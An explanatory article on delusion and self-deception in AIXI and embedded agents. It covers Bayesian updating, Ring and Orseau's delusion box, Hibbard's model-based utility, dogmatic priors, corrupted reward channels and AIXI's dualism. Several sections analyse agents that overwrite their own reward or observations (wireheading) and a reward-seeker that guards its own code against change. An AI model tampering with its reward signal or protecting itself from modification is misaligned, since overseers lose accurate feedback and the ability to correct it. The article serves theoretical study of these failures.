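# Delusion and Self-Deception in AIXI and in Embedded Agents

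## What are AIXI, embedded agents, delusion and self-deception?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It describes what an agent would do if it started out knowing nothing about its surroundings and had unlimited computing power. The agent considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to simple environments than to complicated ones, updates the weights as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out the calculation, but theorists use it as a point of comparison. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) treats the theory behind AIXI as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence that passes through human-level AI.

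AIXI forgets nothing, considers every hypothesis that a program could express, and makes no mistakes in reasoning, so it seems unlikely to suffer from delusion. If it can still hold a false belief and keep it, carelessness cannot be the cause. Unlike AIXI, physical agents, whether human or artificial, are part of the world they reason about, and so are their memories and the machinery they reason with. Whether AIXI can be deluded or deceive itself, and what changes once the agent is inside its world, depends a good deal on what "delusion" and "self-deception" mean.

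### Actions, percepts and histories

AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$, made up of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are the movements of its motors and the data it sends over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

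The history is the full sequence of past actions and percepts. A policy is a rule that takes a history and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action. An environment is a rule that takes a history and an action and returns a probability for each possible percept. AIXI needs the whole history because the environment may react to something the agent did a thousand steps ago. In many textbook problems, by contrast, the latest observation contains everything the agent needs to choose well.

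### How AIXI chooses an action

The agent begins with a mixture of environments. It does not know which environment it is in, so it gives every candidate $\nu$ a prior weight $w(\nu)$ greater than zero and averages their predictions:

$$\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})$$

Here $a_{<t}$ and $e_{<t}$ stand for all actions and percepts before step $t$, and $\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})$ is the probability that environment $\nu$ would produce those percepts in response to those actions. In AIXI the candidates are all computable environments, along with those whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. Each has a weight proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*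 (Hutter, 2012) traces this prior to Epicurus, who advised keeping every hypothesis consistent with the evidence, and to Ockham, who preferred the simplest.

Next comes updating. After each percept the agent applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies an environment's old weight by the probability it gave to what happened and then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. Written for the whole history $h$ at once:

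$$w(\nu \mid h) = \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}$$

The agent's percepts come from the true environment, while its expectations come from the mixture. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, makes clear that only the percepts bring the mixture closer to the truth.

Last comes planning. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) gives the current short definition: AIXI is the optimal policy in the mixture environment. It behaves as someone would who knew for certain that the world was the weighted average $\xi$ and wanted as much reward from it as possible. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write all of this in one line:

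$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program; $q$ is a program that represents a possible environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, would output exactly the observations and rewards $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. This sequence starts at step 1, so the formula updates on the agent's past by excluding programs whose output doesn't match it. The square brackets hold the total reward from the current step $k$ to the last step $m$ that the agent cares about. The alternating maxima and sums look ahead over the steps in between, taking a maximum over each action, because the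 agent chooses it, and a weighted sum over each percept, which the environment determines. The $\arg\max$ selects the action with the highest weighted total. The formula omits the rescaling in Bayes' rule, which would divide every option's total by the same number and so would not change the choice.

As a toy example, suppose the agent considers only two environments, "Coin" and "Steady", and can pull a lever or press a button. The button always gives a reward of 0.7 in both environments. The lever gives a reward of 1 every time in Steady, but in Coin it gives 1 with probability one half and otherwise 0. Suppose also that the shortest program for Coin is three bits long and the shortest for Steady is five. (These lengths are invented, and which of two short programs is shorter depends on the universal machine.) The weights are then 1/8 and 1/32, which normalize to 0.8 and 0.2.

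The agent pulls the lever and it pays. Coin gave this a probability of 0.5 and Steady a probability of 1, so the products are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Dividing each by their sum, 0.6, gives 2/3 and 1/3. Further paid pulls continue the shift:

| Pulls so far, all paid | Weight of Coin | Weight of Steady | Expected reward of the next pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
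| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

If a single pull paid nothing, Steady's weight would drop to zero and stay there, because Steady gave that outcome a probability of zero.

The button gives a reward of 0.7, while the first pull of the lever has an expected reward of only 0.6, so with one step left the agent would press the button. With six steps left it would pull the lever, because pressing the button throughout yields 4.2, while pulling the lever until it first fails and then switching to the button yields about 4.25 on average. (With five steps left, the button is still better, 3.50 to 3.49.) The extra reward comes from the chance of discovering that the environment is Steady. AIXI explores only because information may increase its later reward, and it stops when it calculates that the expected gain from exploring is less than the reward it would give up.

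No real machine can perform AIXI's calculation. Leike proves that no program can converge on AIXI's exact choices, but that for any margin chosen in advance, a program can converge on a policy whose expected reward falls short by less than that margin. Scaled-down versions of AIXI can run because they consider a much smaller class of environments. Hutter reports that one learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being told the rules.

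### Perfect memory and dualism

Besides unlimited computation, AIXI rests on two idealisations that matter for delusion.

An agent has *perfect memory* if the input to its every decision is the true history, the sequence of actions it actually took and percepts it actually received. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring require the stored record to contain exactly as many action–observation pairs as there have been steps, and to begin with the previous record, unchanged. The requirement concerns only what reached the agent, so if a camera pointed at a painted backdrop produces a misleading observation, an agent with perfect memory will remember that observation exactly.

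*Dualism* means that the agent is outside its environment and exchanges only actions and percepts with it. Nothing in the environment can read the agent's program, alter its memory, slow its reasoning or switch it off. Leike assumes dualism throughout, and considers it accurate for a program that plays chess, Go or video games but often false elsewhere, because real agents are inside their environment, which also does their computing.

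The two assumptions are distinct. An agent could be entirely separate from its world and still have a poor memory by design. Theorists have also relaxed the separation between agent and world one piece at a time. Orseau and Ring let the environment rewrite the agent's memory while its program stays fixed, and in related work they let the environment read the program without changing it. Each relaxation exposes the agent to different mistakes, so it matters which assumption an argument about AIXI depends on.

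### Embedded agents

An embedded agent is part of the environment that it reasons about and acts on. Demski and Garrabrant explain the idea with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through a screen and affects only through a controller. He can hold the entire game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei, but Demski and Garrabrant think nobody has an equally good theory of Emmy. They list four features that set agents like her apart.

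An embedded agent does not have well-defined input and output channels. AIXI treats the world as a function that takes an action and returns a percept. For an embedded agent such as Emmy, her own action is part of the world, and copies of her elsewhere may be making the same choice for the same reasons. It is then unclear what she should hold fixed when she asks what would happen if she acted differently.

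An embedded agent is also smaller than its environment. AIXI does Bayesian updating by starting with a complete list of possible worlds and ruling out those the evidence contradicts. Emmy cannot store even one fully detailed description of her world, so no list she could write down would include it.

Emmy can reason about herself and improve herself, which AIXI has no occasion to do because its hypotheses concern only the environment. She may therefore also be wrong about herself, including how she reasons, what she will do tomorrow, or whether a change to her own program will serve her present goals.

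Finally, an embedded agent is made of the same kinds of parts as its environment. Other things can damage or rewrite those parts, and the parts can work against one another. For example, a subroutine that Emmy starts for one task might begin to pursue its own goal.

Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating the four features as separate. For instance, Emmy can improve herself because she consists of parts, and the world has room for copies of her because it is so much larger than she is. Memory is the clearest example of how one of these features matters for delusion. If memory is a physical part of the world, the agent may or may not have a true record of the past.

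### Three senses of "delusion"

Writers on ideal agents use the word "delusion" for at least three things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

One kind of delusion is the replacement of observations. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study agents with access to a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its inputs before it receives them. An agent that uses the box to set its reward to the maximum is deluded in their sense. It need not believe anything false, and may correctly assign a high probability to the hypothesis that it is receiving a signal it made itself. Ring and Orseau point out that their reward-seeking agent, unlike a human drug user, can still reason and take in information about the world.

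Delusion can also mean simply a false belief. For an agent whose beliefs are probabilities, this is a high probability on something untrue. Such a belief can arise without tampering or faulty reasoning. Suppose the true environment in the toy case is Coin. There is a one in eight chance that the first three pulls all pay, and the agent then gives a weight of 2/3 to Steady, the wrong environment. The first unpaid pull will correct it.

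The third sense of "delusion", which is closest to the ordinary use of the word and is the one used here, is a false belief that persists because of how the agent receives or handles evidence. The false belief produced by the lucky streak at the lever does not qualify, because it lasts only until contrary evidence arrives. It would qualify if a filter made every unpaid pull look paid to the agent, or if the agent's updating rule gave unpaid pulls too little weight. Replaced observations can cause a delusion but are not themselves one, and an agent can have a delusion even if its observations are untouched.

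### Self-deception

Unlike anything described so far, self-deception requires the agent to have a part in its own error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006, revised 2023) warns that philosophers dispute nearly every aspect of the subject, including its definition, but offers a minimal description. On this description, some motivation or emotion leads a person to acquire and keep what seems to be a false belief despite contrary evidence, and the person may behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth.

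The traditional approach models self-deception on one person deceiving another, where the deceiver knows that a claim is false and intentionally gets someone else to believe it. If deceiver and victim are the same person, two paradoxes follow. The static paradox is that the person must believe the claim is false, as deceiver, and believe it is true, as victim, at the same time. The dynamic paradox arises in the process of deceiving oneself, because a person who sets out to trick herself knows what she is doing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, awareness of the intention would interfere with the success of the project. A minority of philosophers have concluded that self-deception is impossible or incoherent.

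Both paradoxes are harder to resolve for an agent like AIXI. The probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to one, so a single set of probabilities cannot make both likely. The agent also has perfect memory, so every step it took to mislead itself stays in the history it uses to form its next beliefs.

Philosophers who try to resolve the paradoxes fall roughly into two camps. Intentionalists model self-deception on ordinary deception. On Donald Davidson's account, a painful belief motivates a person to acquire the opposite belief. The encyclopedia's example is a Nazi official who recognises that his actions implicate him in serious evil and, because he recognises it, tries to persuade himself that they do not. To explain how such a plan could avoid defeating itself, Davidson posits a boundary within the mind between the conflicting attitudes.

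The other camp holds that self-deception does not require an intention to deceive oneself. Alfred Mele treats it as a kind of motivationally biased belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates views of this kind with a mother, Allison, who wants her daughter not to have learning difficulties, misreads the evidence because of that wish, and comes to believe that all is well. She has no plan to mislead herself, and on Mele's view she need never have believed the unwelcome truth. Mele proposes conditions that are together sufficient for entering self-deception: the belief is false, the person treats relevant data in a motivationally biased way, this treatment causes the belief by a normal route, and the data the person has favour the opposite conclusion. In 2012 he added that the person consciously thinks there is a significant chance that the belief is false, and that she reaches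 the belief through reflective reasoning which she wrongly takes to be properly directed.

Mele's account avoids both paradoxes because it needs neither contradictory beliefs nor a secret plan. The main objection is that it explains too much. People want many things to be true without coming to believe them, and José Luis Bermúdez, an intentionalist, asks why desire should bias belief in some cases and not others. An intention would explain the difference. Mele replies that the bias depends on which mistakes a person most wants to avoid. Josh loves a certain chocolate and would rather be wrong in thinking that its producers treat farmers fairly than wrong in thinking that they exploit them, so he needs less evidence to believe the first than the second. The bias should weaken when a comforting error would have serious consequences. This is a reasonable answer for Josh, but it makes self-deception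 look more like a way of managing risk than like deceit.

The dispute matters less for artificial agents, because an agent such as AIXI has a stated objective and nobody has to guess at its motives. One definition can then cover both accounts: an agent deceives itself when it causes or sustains its own false or unsupported belief because having that belief serves one of its goals. The goal may act through an explicit plan, as in Davidson's account, or by biasing how the agent treats evidence, as in Mele's. AIXI by definition cannot weigh data in a biased way, because it uses Bayes' rule, which has no term for how pleasant or profitable a hypothesis would be. If AIXI deceives itself at all, it must do so by choosing actions that affect what it observes.

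Three tests can then sort the cases. The first is whether the belief is false, or at least unsupported by the agent's evidence so far. The second is whether it persists when contrary evidence is available. The third is whether the agent brings it about for a purpose, so that it would have acted or reasoned differently if the belief were of no use to it. The belief produced by the lucky streak at the lever passes only the first test. If a stranger fits a filter to the agent's sensors, the resulting belief may pass the first two tests but not the third, which makes it delusion without self-deception. An agent that knowingly sets its own reward signal to the maximum acts for a purpose, but if it has no false belief about what it is doing, it fails the first test and has not deceived itself. Allison's case passes all three, provided that a wish can count as a purpose.

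## Can AIXI be deluded about the world?

AIXI normally influences its percepts only by acting on the world that produces them. Ring and Orseau expected an intelligent agent in the real world to find a more direct way to influence its percepts, because it would have considerable control over things close to it, including its own sensors. In 2011 they modelled this with the delusion box and asked which kinds of agent would use it.

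### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau split the environment in two. The inner environment is the world proper, which responds to what the agent does and produces an observation $o^e_t$ at each step. The delusion box sits between the inner environment and the agent. It applies a function $d_t$ to the observation, and the agent receives only the result:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

The agent writes this function itself. Each of its actions has two parts, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$, where $d_t$ is a program for the box to run and $a^e_t$ is an ordinary action in the inner environment. Observations here include the reward, so the box can change the reward too. At the start, the box runs a program that leaves observations unchanged. A robot with such a box could keep its camera images unchanged and replace every reward with the highest possible one.

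The box and the inner environment together form a computable environment, so AIXI already has a hypothesis that fits them. It must learn from experience that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to assign the box's existence whatever probability their arguments require.

### Four agents and the box

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that learn and plan in the same way but differ in what they value and how they weigh the future.

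The *reward-seeking* agent values the reward signal, and AIXI is a special case of it. Let $p$ be its probability that the box exists, and $\bar r$ the reward per step that it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the agent programs the box to show a constant reward of 1, it expects at least $p \cdot 1$, even if the attempt earns nothing in worlds without a box. If it doesn't use the box, it expects at most $p\bar r + (1-p) \cdot 1$, which generously assumes a perfect reward in every world without one. Using the box is therefore better once

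$$p > p\bar r + (1-p), \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 without the box will use it once $p$ exceeds 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If it expects 0.9, the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The threshold rises with the reward the agent expects without the box, but it stays below 1 as long as $\bar r$ does, so enough evidence of the box will lead the agent to use it.

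The formula gives the latest point at which the agent would start using the box, but the agent may well start earlier, because the formula compares the worst case for using the box with the best case for leaving it alone. If the agent expected $\bar r$ in worlds without a box as well, the condition would be $p > \bar r$, which gives thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 for the two cases.

The *goal-seeking* agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached a goal, which can happen only once. This utility halves with every step of delay, so the agent looks for the quickest route. Suppose that three observations in the right order would satisfy the goal, and that producing them would take ten steps without the box but only three with it. By Ring and Orseau's formula, the agent then uses the box once $p$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or 1/128. If the route without the box were longer, the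 agent would need even less evidence of a box before using it.

The *prediction-seeking* agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. Such a predictor makes roughly $-\log_2 w$ errors before it settles on an environment with prior weight $w$, because each error eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. Suppose that all environments with a box have a combined weight of 0.2 and that the true one has a weight of 0.001. The agent makes about two errors before it concludes that there is a box, and about ten before it works out exactly which world it is in. Long before it identifies its world, it can therefore program the box to show something perfectly predictable and never make another error.

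The *knowledge-seeking* agent has the opposite goal. It tries to rule out as many environments as it can by minimizing the total weight of those that fit its history at some fixed distance in the future. The box helps little with this, because a given program makes the box show the same thing in every environment that has one. However long the agent uses the box, the remaining weight cannot fall below 0.2. Observing the inner environment can bring it down towards 0.001.

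| Agent | What it values | What it has the box do | Does it still observe the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward signal | Set the reward to 1 | Yes, apart from the reward |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a goal | Show those observations | No |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions | Show a predictable sequence | No |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out environments | Nothing, most of the time | Yes |

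Ring and Orseau present most of these results as "statements" backed by "arguments" rather than as proved theorems. The statement about the knowledge-seeker rules out only consistent use of the delusion box, and it concerns an agent that already knows the true environment. They expect a learning agent to come to resemble that agent.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the argument relies on the box being unable to generate random observations. A knowledge-seeker of the 2011 kind is drawn to anything it can't predict. *AIXIjs* says that a rich enough source of noise, such as a detuned television, would keep similar agents watching forever and stop them exploring. A box that could produce noise would presumably attract them in the same way. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) contrasts such an entropy-seeking agent with an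 information-seeking one, whose utility is how much it expects to learn about which environment it is in. Pure noise has no value to the information-seeking agent because it is equally likely under every hypothesis. Whether a knowledge-seeker resists the box therefore depends on how knowledge is defined.

### Does the agent believe anything false?

An agent that sets its own reward to 1 need not be mistaken about having done so, because the program it sent to the box is part of an action, and an agent with perfect memory keeps every action in its history. An agent whose memory can be altered has no such guarantee. Every environment with a box assigned probability 1 to the reward of 1, so observing it leaves their relative weights unchanged. Environments without a box may lose weight if they assigned the reward a lower probability. The fake reward is therefore evidence that the box works,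 but not that the world has improved.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about a chess-playing agent that gets a reward of 1 for winning. The agent can modify its sensor to report 1 whatever happens on the board, and it does so because it correctly predicts that the sensor will then report 1. This prediction need not change its beliefs about the board. Such tampering is usually called "wireheading", after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the reward centres of their own brains. Everitt and Hutter compare the agent's choice to Robert Nozick's experience machine, a hypothetical device that offers the most pleasant delusions in return for giving up a useful life. A reward-seeking agent would enter the machine knowing that it produces delusions.

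The reward-seeker can also keep observing the world, because it needs to overwrite only the reward. Later in their paper, Ring and Orseau give it a reason to do so by letting the environment rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified case where the agent receives the unaltered signal alongside the fake reward, the best reward-seeking policy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code intact. The reward-seeker collects fake rewards while watching the real world for threats to its code.

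The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker are worse off, because they have to replace the observations themselves. Ring and Orseau describe them as blinding themselves to the real world, and consider them closer to human drug users. If the environment can damage the prediction-seeker, it needs information to survive, but new information will cause prediction errors.

A Bayesian agent that cannot see a coin land gives heads a probability of one half, which is ignorance rather than delusion. But blindness can preserve an error that the agent already had. Suppose a prediction-seeker has seen the lever from the toy example give a reward three times in a row, and so gives a weight of 2/3 to Steady, although the true environment is Coin. If it now has the box show one fixed observation forever, it will never see a pull go unrewarded, and the weight of Steady will stay at 2/3. This is a delusion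 in the strict sense, but not self-deception, because the agent wanted a predictable observation, not a particular belief about the lever.

### Hibbard's remedy: utility computed on a model of the world

All three agents that use the box value something about their observations. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed making them value something about the world instead. The agent infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes its utility from the state of that model. Hibbard uses his dogs as an example. He cannot see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and is content, because he cares about the dogs and not about the sight of them. A fake image of happy dogs would be useless to him and would make it harder to look after the real ones.

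He works through two small examples. In the second, simpler one, the environment contains a hidden bit that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent observes this bit unless it uses the delusion box, which lets it replace its observation with a value it chooses. At each step the agent guesses the bit's next value, and it gets a utility of 1 if the guess matches the hidden bit itself.

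During a training period, the agent can discover that its observation and the bit are separate. When it overwrites the observation for a step or two and then stops, the observation always returns to its earlier value, so something other than the observation must have stored that value. From then on, the agent's utility depends on the bit as it appears in the learned model.

If the agent leaves its observation alone, it can predict the bit on three steps out of every four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average utility of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it keeps overwriting the observation, it loses track of the bit and its average drops to 0.5, so it has no reason to use the box. Hibbard thinks this holds more generally, because an agent with model-based utility does best when it can estimate the state of the world accurately, which requires it to keep observing. He also proves that,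 under certain assumptions, such an agent would not rewrite its own utility function to get utility from the box.

Hibbard himself states several of the remedy's limits. His two examples do not prove anything about agents in general. The designer has to describe what the agent should value before the agent has learned its model, and the description may match nothing in the model, or several things. In a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything without observing it, so it no longer has a reason to protect its observations. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) develops mathematical tools for giving AIXI any continuous utility function in place of rewards, but some of those functions depend only on observations, and an agent with one of them would be as vulnerable to the delusion box as the goal-seeker is.

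Everitt and Hutter designed an agent that treats rewards as evidence about its utility function, so that the designer would not have to write one down. In the unconstrained version, tampering does lead to a false belief, because the agent updates as if every reward were accurate. A chess agent that has fixed its sensor at 1 becomes certain that its current position is a win. Everitt and Hutter prevent this by permitting only actions after which the agent's probability that the sensor will report a given reward equals its probability that this reward is the true value of the position. Suppose the possible rewards are −1, 0 and 1 and the agent has no idea which positions are wins. It then assigns a probability of 1/3 to the true value being 1, but the fixed sensor will report 1 with near certainty, so the agent may not fix the sensor. They leave open how to build an agent whose two sets of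 probabilities reliably agree when nothing has been tampered with.

Hibbard's approach also makes the agent more dependent on an accurate model of the world. A reward-seeker with a poor model may still collect its rewards, but an agent that computes its utility from a model can be satisfied by something that does not exist. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) accepts that the method needs an accurate model and replies that agents without one have simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This reply is fair, but it leaves open whether an ideal learner could be stuck with a wrong model.

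### Beliefs that AIXI never tests

AIXI could be deluded about the world. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a badly chosen prior, called a dogmatic prior, can make AIXI expect disaster if it ever departs from a fixed policy. AIXI then never departs from the policy, so it never learns whether the disaster would happen.

AIXI's prior depends on the length of programs, and this depends on the universal machine that runs them. For pure prediction the choice of machine hardly matters, since it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no comparable guarantee. They take any computable policy $\pi$ and any ordinary mixture $\xi$, and build an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. At the first departure, $\nu$ sends the agent to "hell", where the reward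 is 0 for ever. They then combine the two:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The new mixture still gives some weight to every computable environment, so it is a legitimate prior for AIXI. While the agent follows $\pi$, the weights after rescaling are $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$. Departing from $\pi$ earns nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 per step under $\xi$, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. The agent will keep following $\pi$ as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so.

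In the lever and button example, let $\varepsilon$ be 0.1 and let the fixed policy be to press the button. The agent gives a weight of about 0.91 to the hypothesis that touching the lever leads to hell. It expects a reward of at most 0.09 per step from pulling the lever, so it presses the button. Suppose the lever would actually give a reward of 1 every time. Each press of the button yields 0.7, as both hypotheses predicted, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same number. After a million presses, the agent is still as confident as it was at the start that touching the lever leads to hell, and it has missed out on 300,000 units of reward.

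This belief is a delusion because it is false and persists even though the agent could get contrary evidence with one pull. Nothing has tampered with the agent's observations or memory, and it has applied Bayes' rule correctly. The agent has not deceived itself either, since the belief serves none of its goals and it would be better off without it.

AIXI can stay wrong about the world because its actions affect what data it sees. A passive learner, which receives the same evidence whatever it believes, will eventually overcome a bias in a universal prior. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but may remain wrong about those it never takes. An agent's beliefs about its own future choices can go untested in a similar way. Leike and Hutter give an example in which the agent predicts a sequence of bits and is rewarded for each correct answer. A dogmatic prior can make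 AIXI follow a policy that gets only one bit in three right, which is worse than tossing a coin, because AIXI expects to be punished later if it deviates. An agent that cares only about the next step isn't deterred by future punishment, so it predicts well.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such a prior depends on unnatural universal machines, which is a reason to doubt that anyone would choose it. However, there is no accepted account of what makes a universal machine natural, and they describe one serious attempt to find such an account as unsuccessful. The dogmatic machine can also be close to an ordinary one. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, a program written for the ordinary machine needs only four extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. A designer could perhaps avoid the worst cases by testing the prior on simple problems, though this would only catch dogmas the designer had thought of.

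Changing the prior does not remove the problem. *AIXIjs* reports a theorem by Orseau and Leike that whichever universal prior AIXI has, there is some computable environment in which it eventually stops exploring, settles for a policy that falls short of the best one by half of the possible reward, and never improves. Ring and Orseau use the same style of proof for an agent that values only the survival of its code. They imagine an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever it takes a certain action. The agent sensibly learns to avoid that action. If the action later becomes harmless, the agent will never find out, and its once-accurate belief that the action is dangerous will have become a delusion.

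The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than it calculates is best. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding a component such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. In the example above, the agent would eventually pick a hypothesis on which the lever is safe, pull it, and discover that it gives a reward. Another method, BayesExp, switches to exploring whenever the agent expects to learn more than a set amount.

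Leike and Hutter note that exploring requires BayesExp to take actions that it considers likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. If the lever really did lead to hell, the exploring agent would end up there. A deluded agent and a justifiably cautious one have the same evidence, and only pulling the lever could distinguish them. AIXI's refusal to pull it is therefore reasonable given its prior, even when the belief behind the refusal is false.

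### Environments that yield identical percepts

Sometimes an agent cannot find out which hypothesis is true, however much it explores. *AIXIjs* mentions the hypothesis that emeralds are green until next Tuesday and blue afterwards, which nobody can refute today but anyone with an emerald can test on Wednesday. If two environments produce the same percepts forever, whatever the agent does, it can never tell them apart.

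*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) shows how to construct such a pair. Each state of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the agent observes. Any such world has a counterpart in which every true reward $x$ becomes $1-x$ and the corruption function undoes this change before applying the original corruption. The agent therefore observes the same reward in each state of both worlds. For instance, a robot may observe a high reward whenever it stands in the shower. Standing there is good in one world, but in the other it is bad and the shower corrupts the signal.

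Both hypotheses give every possible history the same probability, so Bayes' rule never changes their relative weights. If the agent starts with 0.8 on one and 0.2 on the other, it will have the same ratio after a million steps. Perfect memory makes no difference, because the two worlds would leave identical records. Yet a policy that earns an average true reward of 0.9 in the first world earns 0.1 in the second. If the best possible average is 1 in both, every policy falls at least 0.5 short of it in one of them. The paper concludes that without some assumption about how rewards can be corrupted, "all agents are essentially lost".

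Whether AIXI is *wrong* in such a case depends on what counts as one of its beliefs. AIXI uses its hypotheses only to predict percepts, so the two worlds are the same environment to AIXI. Different programs may represent them, but AIXI never has to choose between these programs and loses no observed reward by ignoring the difference. An agent with Hibbard's model-based utility does have to choose, because its utility depends on what lies behind the percepts according to its model. It will favour whichever world has the shorter description. If that world is the wrong one, the agent has a false belief that it can never correct. The belief still fails the second test for delusion, because there is no contrary evidence for the agent to miss.

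## Is AIXI mistaken about what it is?

AIXI's hypotheses are all about its environment, and none of them describes AIXI. If someone ran a close approximation of AIXI on a computer in a laboratory, the computer would be part of the environment, just like the benches and the walls. The agent could learn a great deal about that computer, but it could not hypothesize that the computer was doing its thinking.

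### What AIXI's hypotheses leave out

Two features of AIXI exclude this hypothesis. The first is that each of its hypotheses is a program that takes actions as input and returns percepts. None of these programs specifies where the actions come from, so none can describe them as coming from a machine inside the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI believes its policy is fixed and that nothing in the environment can overwrite it. Alexei is in the same position, since his video game cannot rewire his brain.

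The other feature is that AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than any environment it considers, because they depend on comparing averages over all of those environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* applies this to two interacting copies of AIXI. Each is part of the other's environment, so the true environment is not among those that either considers. The same holds for a single AIXI whose world contains the machine that runs it. Theorists can remove this second obstacle with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it.

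Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argues that AIXI's main fault is dualism, and that it would have this fault even if it were computable. He presents the argument as a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Much of it concerns AIXItl, a reduced version that considers only programs up to a length $l$ and a running time $t$. A large enough computer could run AIXItl, but AIXItl is too big to be one of its own hypotheses. Xia proposes mounting a scanner over its transistors and feeding it the readings as observations, so that it can learn how its hardware relates to its body and surroundings. Bensinger accepts that the agent would learn to predict the scanner. But it would still plan as if all its future actions would result from updating on an intact memory, because Hutter defined it that way and the scanner's readings can't change the definition.

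This leaves open how much the agent can learn about its hardware by ordinary means. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, discusses a game devised by Nate Soares in which a box holds ten prizes. An agent can take one, or do a very long calculation that lets it take all ten, but the box destroys the prizes if it detects too much heat from the agent's computer. Soares thinks AIXI could not conceive that thinking for longer might overheat its computer. Wyeth replies that an approximation of AIXI with control over its own computations would learn how they affect the temperature, as it would learn any other regularity in its percepts. He suggests a harder version in which the heat makes the agent take actions it did not intend. AIXI would not learn to expect this, because it plans its decisions rather than predicting them.

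### The anvil problem

If AIXI thinks that nothing in the environment can harm it directly, it might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what would happen. This is called the anvil problem, and the Alignment Forum's wiki entry on it cites a 2008 comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky.

What AIXI would expect to see after the anvil landed depends on its experience. Bensinger suggests that an agent that had always been in a laboratory would probably expect to keep seeing it. If grit on the camera lens had sometimes obscured its view, it might expect to see better once the camera was gone.

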